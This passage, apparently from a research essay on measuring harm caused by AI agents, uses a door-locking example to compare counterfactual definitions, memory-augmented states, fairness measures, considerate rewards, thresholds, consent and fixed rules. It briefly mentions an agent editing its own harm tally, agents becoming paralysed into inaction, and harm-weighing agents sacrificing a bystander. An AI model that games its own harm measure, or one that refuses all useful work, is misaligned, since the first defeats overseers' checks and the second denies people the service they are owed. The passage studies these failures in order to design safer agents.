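The definition can also imply that someone caused harm when it seems they didn't. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands by. If the officer tries to rescue him, one sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, another sniper will. The officer does nothing and the soldier is shot, but nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed him. This result comes from the same freedom to hold facts fixed that solved the problem of the timer. The definition is also intractable to compute when there are many variables, though Beckers and colleagues expect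 most models in practice to be small.

The case of Bob's money is also an objection. He ends up with $1, so if the default d is $1, the theft counts as harmless. To get a harm of K, we would have to set d to at least 1 + K dollars, but Bob had no reason to expect that much. I think the problem is how we define the outcome, not the default. If the outcome includes how much money Bob had at each moment, then he was below $1 from the theft until the gift, and we can count that as harm without raising d.

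*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) restates these definitions in terms of an AI system's internal model of causes and effects. Expected harm then also depends on what the model includes, so an agent whose model contains doors but no residents will expect to do no harm by locking a door. The paper also gives utility only two values, so 40 seconds behind a locked door can easily get the same score as 40 minutes.

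### Putting the past into the state

The simplest measure that counts temporary harm is a utility defined over the whole history, such as the sum of the resident's welfare in every minute. Other utilities of this kind can treat 40 minutes in a row as worse than 40 separate minutes, or depend on whether she agreed before the door locked or only afterwards. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) takes a related approach by looking for side effects in patterns over time.

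The practical difficulty is that standard training methods assume the agent can choose well by looking only at the current state. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) show how to get around this. They begin with two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B. In the first, A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and B gets the same in each of the next two. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country. But under the first plan, B is behind by 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 doses at the end of the four months respectively, while under the second it is never behind at the end of a month. The equal totals at the end do not help anyone in B who fell ill while waiting.

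"Long-term fairness" is scored only at the end, "periodic fairness" at regular intervals and "anytime fairness" at every step. Like f(s_T), long-term fairness misses harms that are undone before the end. Periodic checks can also miss harms if they are too far apart. Someone who inspected the building at 1:30 and 3:00 would find the door unlocked both times, even though it was locked in between.

Their solution is to add a memory m to the state and update it at each step:

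m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

For the building, m could be the number of minutes each resident has spent locked in. After the afternoon in (a), the state is "unlocked, 40 minutes", and if the agent had left the door alone it would be "unlocked, 0 minutes". The two histories no longer end in the same state, so the proof at the start of this section doesn't apply. (The agent must not be able to edit the tally, or it will have a new way to erase the harm.)

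Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure has a finite number of possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the value for any history. A count of minutes meets these conditions if it stops at 1,440, a full day, but not if it can grow forever. They add that many agents don't run long enough for the limit to matter.

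A newer proposal, *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), keeps the memory bounded by giving past events less weight over time. If the tally shrinks by 10% a day, the resident's loss of 200 falls below 9 after 30 days. This seems reasonable for deciding whose corridor to close next, since an old turn matters less than a recent one. It would be a poor way to judge what the agent did, because the time that has passed doesn't change how bad her pain was.

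An agent can also be fair and still cause harm. If it locked in all 200 residents for 40 minutes, it would treat them equally and get a perfect fairness score. To measure harm, the tally has to compare how each resident fared with how she would have fared otherwise, not with how her neighbors fared.

### Other people's welfare and beliefs

In earlier work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made an agent's reward depend on how other people fare. Most of their formulas add other people's expected future welfare once, when the agent finishes its task. At 2:40 the resident in (a) can look forward to the same evening as if the door had never locked, so those formulas would give the agent no reason to spare her. For agents that share a space at the same time, they use a different reward:

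r = α₁r₁ + Σ_i α_i E[r_i]

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward at each step, and r_i is what another person gains or loses in that step, averaged over the agent's guesses about what that person wants. The weights α_i are called "caring coefficients". The reason for the change is a good example of an undone harm. A worker takes a tool from the shed and carries it around for a whole shift without needing it. The tool is back by evening, but nobody else could use it that day.

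In their test, two simulated agents each had to build a box and there was only one key to the workshop. Every step cost a point. The results depended on how much weight the first agent gave to the second:

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent did | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Used the key, then put it back | −25 | −33 |
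| Above 1 | Let the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Putting the key back lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and kept the second agent from losing 90. But the second agent still did 8 points worse than when it went first, because it had to wait for the key.

An agent rewarded like this needs some idea of what other people want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent imagine itself in the other's position, which would work badly here because software has no use for medicine or a park. A rough guess about what people in general want would work better. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that a resident is in pain and needs something from the lobby, a 10% chance that she is about to go out, and a 20% chance that she will try the door and be frightened. These possibilities add 4, 4 and 24 to the expected loss from locking the door, for a total of 32, even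 though she most likely won't notice.

Some side effects change only what people believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call these epistemic side effects, in two papers that *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites. Penalizing every change in belief would discourage the agent from telling residents anything. Penalizing only false beliefs is more promising, but it measures the wrong thing. From 2:00 to 2:40, the sleeper in (d) wrongly believes that she could walk out if she woke up, so this measure would count against the agent in the one version where her welfare never changes. If the agent had told her about the lock and then locked the door over her objection, all her beliefs would have been true, yet she would have had a stronger complaint.

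### Whether such an agent would do anything at all

Nearly everything an agent does briefly disturbs someone. A delivery robot makes noise, and even a message asking people whether they mind the noise interrupts them. If every passing disturbance counts, the safest policy may be to do nothing, as Li and Shi's agents learned to do when trained on penalties alone. A milder version of this problem may be more likely in practice. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns that a side-effect penalty can make an agent worse at its main task, which gives developers a competitive reason to cut corners on safety.

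Beckers and colleagues raise a form of this objection against using "no treatment" as the default. Under that default, withholding treatment never counts as harm, so an agent that only minimized harm would withhold Treatment 2 even if it were the only treatment available, and half its patients would die instead of a fifth.

One answer to paralysis is to count the harm of doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2. They give no figure for leaving everyone untreated, but the same method gives 46%, because half the patients die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of those. Doing nothing is then by far the most harmful choice. Richens and colleagues object that Treatment 1 leaves nobody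 worse off than no treatment would, and that failing to work as well as an alternative is not harm. I agree about Treatment 1, so I would rather not rely on this definition to answer paralysis.

An agent can weigh harm against the value of the task by maximizing U − λh. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent gives the treatment whenever λ is below 3. Reducing harm can also mean giving up very little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. In the building, the agent would lock the door only if getting the robot through at 2:00 were worth more than the expected loss of 32 and there were no way to do it with a smaller loss, but sending a message would cause a much smaller loss.

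Weighing can handle pain, lost time and fear, because each of them lowers someone's welfare. It is much worse at protecting rights. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. If each life counts as 1, the benefit is 5 and the harm is 1, and an agent that maximizes U − λh kills Billy whenever λ is below 4. Raising λ to 10 protects him only until there are more than 11 patients. In (d), there is no loss of welfare to weigh. Giving one person's interests a very high weight can also cause problems. In one of the simulations in *Be Considerate*, an agent that gave a small weight to a neighbor's interest in her garden walked around it, but one that gave it ten times that weight built a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

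**Thresholds** let the agent ignore small disturbances. Beckers and colleagues replace the single default d with a range within which an outcome is neither a harm nor a benefit. For example, if everyone expects a child's birthday present to cost between $15 and $20, a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child. A designer could ignore the first 5 points that each resident loses in a day. Ordinary noise would then not count against the agent, and the harms in (a), (b) and (c) would be 195, 35 and 115. As with lost time, the threshold has to apply to each person's running tally, not to each action, and it still misses small losses spread over many people.

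**Consent** leaves the decision to someone who knows more than the agent. The resident in (b) knows whether she is on her way to the park or to her sister's wedding, and if she agrees to stay in, (d) stops being a wrong. Consent is a less complete answer to pain, because someone who agrees to 40 painful minutes still has them, and an agent that could have spared her should have done so. The agent can't ask a sleeper without waking her, but it could ask the day before or leave her door alone.

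**Fixed prohibitions** work best for protecting rights. Suppose the agent may never lock an occupied flat without the occupant's permission. Like one of Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules, this applies at every step, so unlocking the door later doesn't excuse a breach. The rule doesn't paralyze the agent, because it can always comply by leaving the door alone. But a designer has to think of the rule in advance and decide on exceptions, such as a chemical leak in the corridor. If the agent causes pain or fear in a way that no rule covers, that harm won't be counted.

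| | (a) Pain | (b) Lost time | (c) Fear | (d) Wrong without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can estimate it | No |
| Threshold on a running tally | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, but it misses small losses spread over many people | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| Consent | Partly, since agreeing doesn't stop the pain | Yes | Mostly, since she knows why the door is locked | Yes |
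| Fixed prohibition | Only if a rule covers the cause | Only if a rule covers the cause | Only if a rule covers the cause | Yes, if someone wrote the rule |

A designer can combine these. At 2:00 the prohibition rules out locking the door, and the agent weighs the remaining options. It could message the third floor and interrupt a few people for ten seconds each, or send the robot at 3:00 and make somebody wait an hour for a parcel. Both options disturb someone slightly, but the agent can still pick one and make the delivery.
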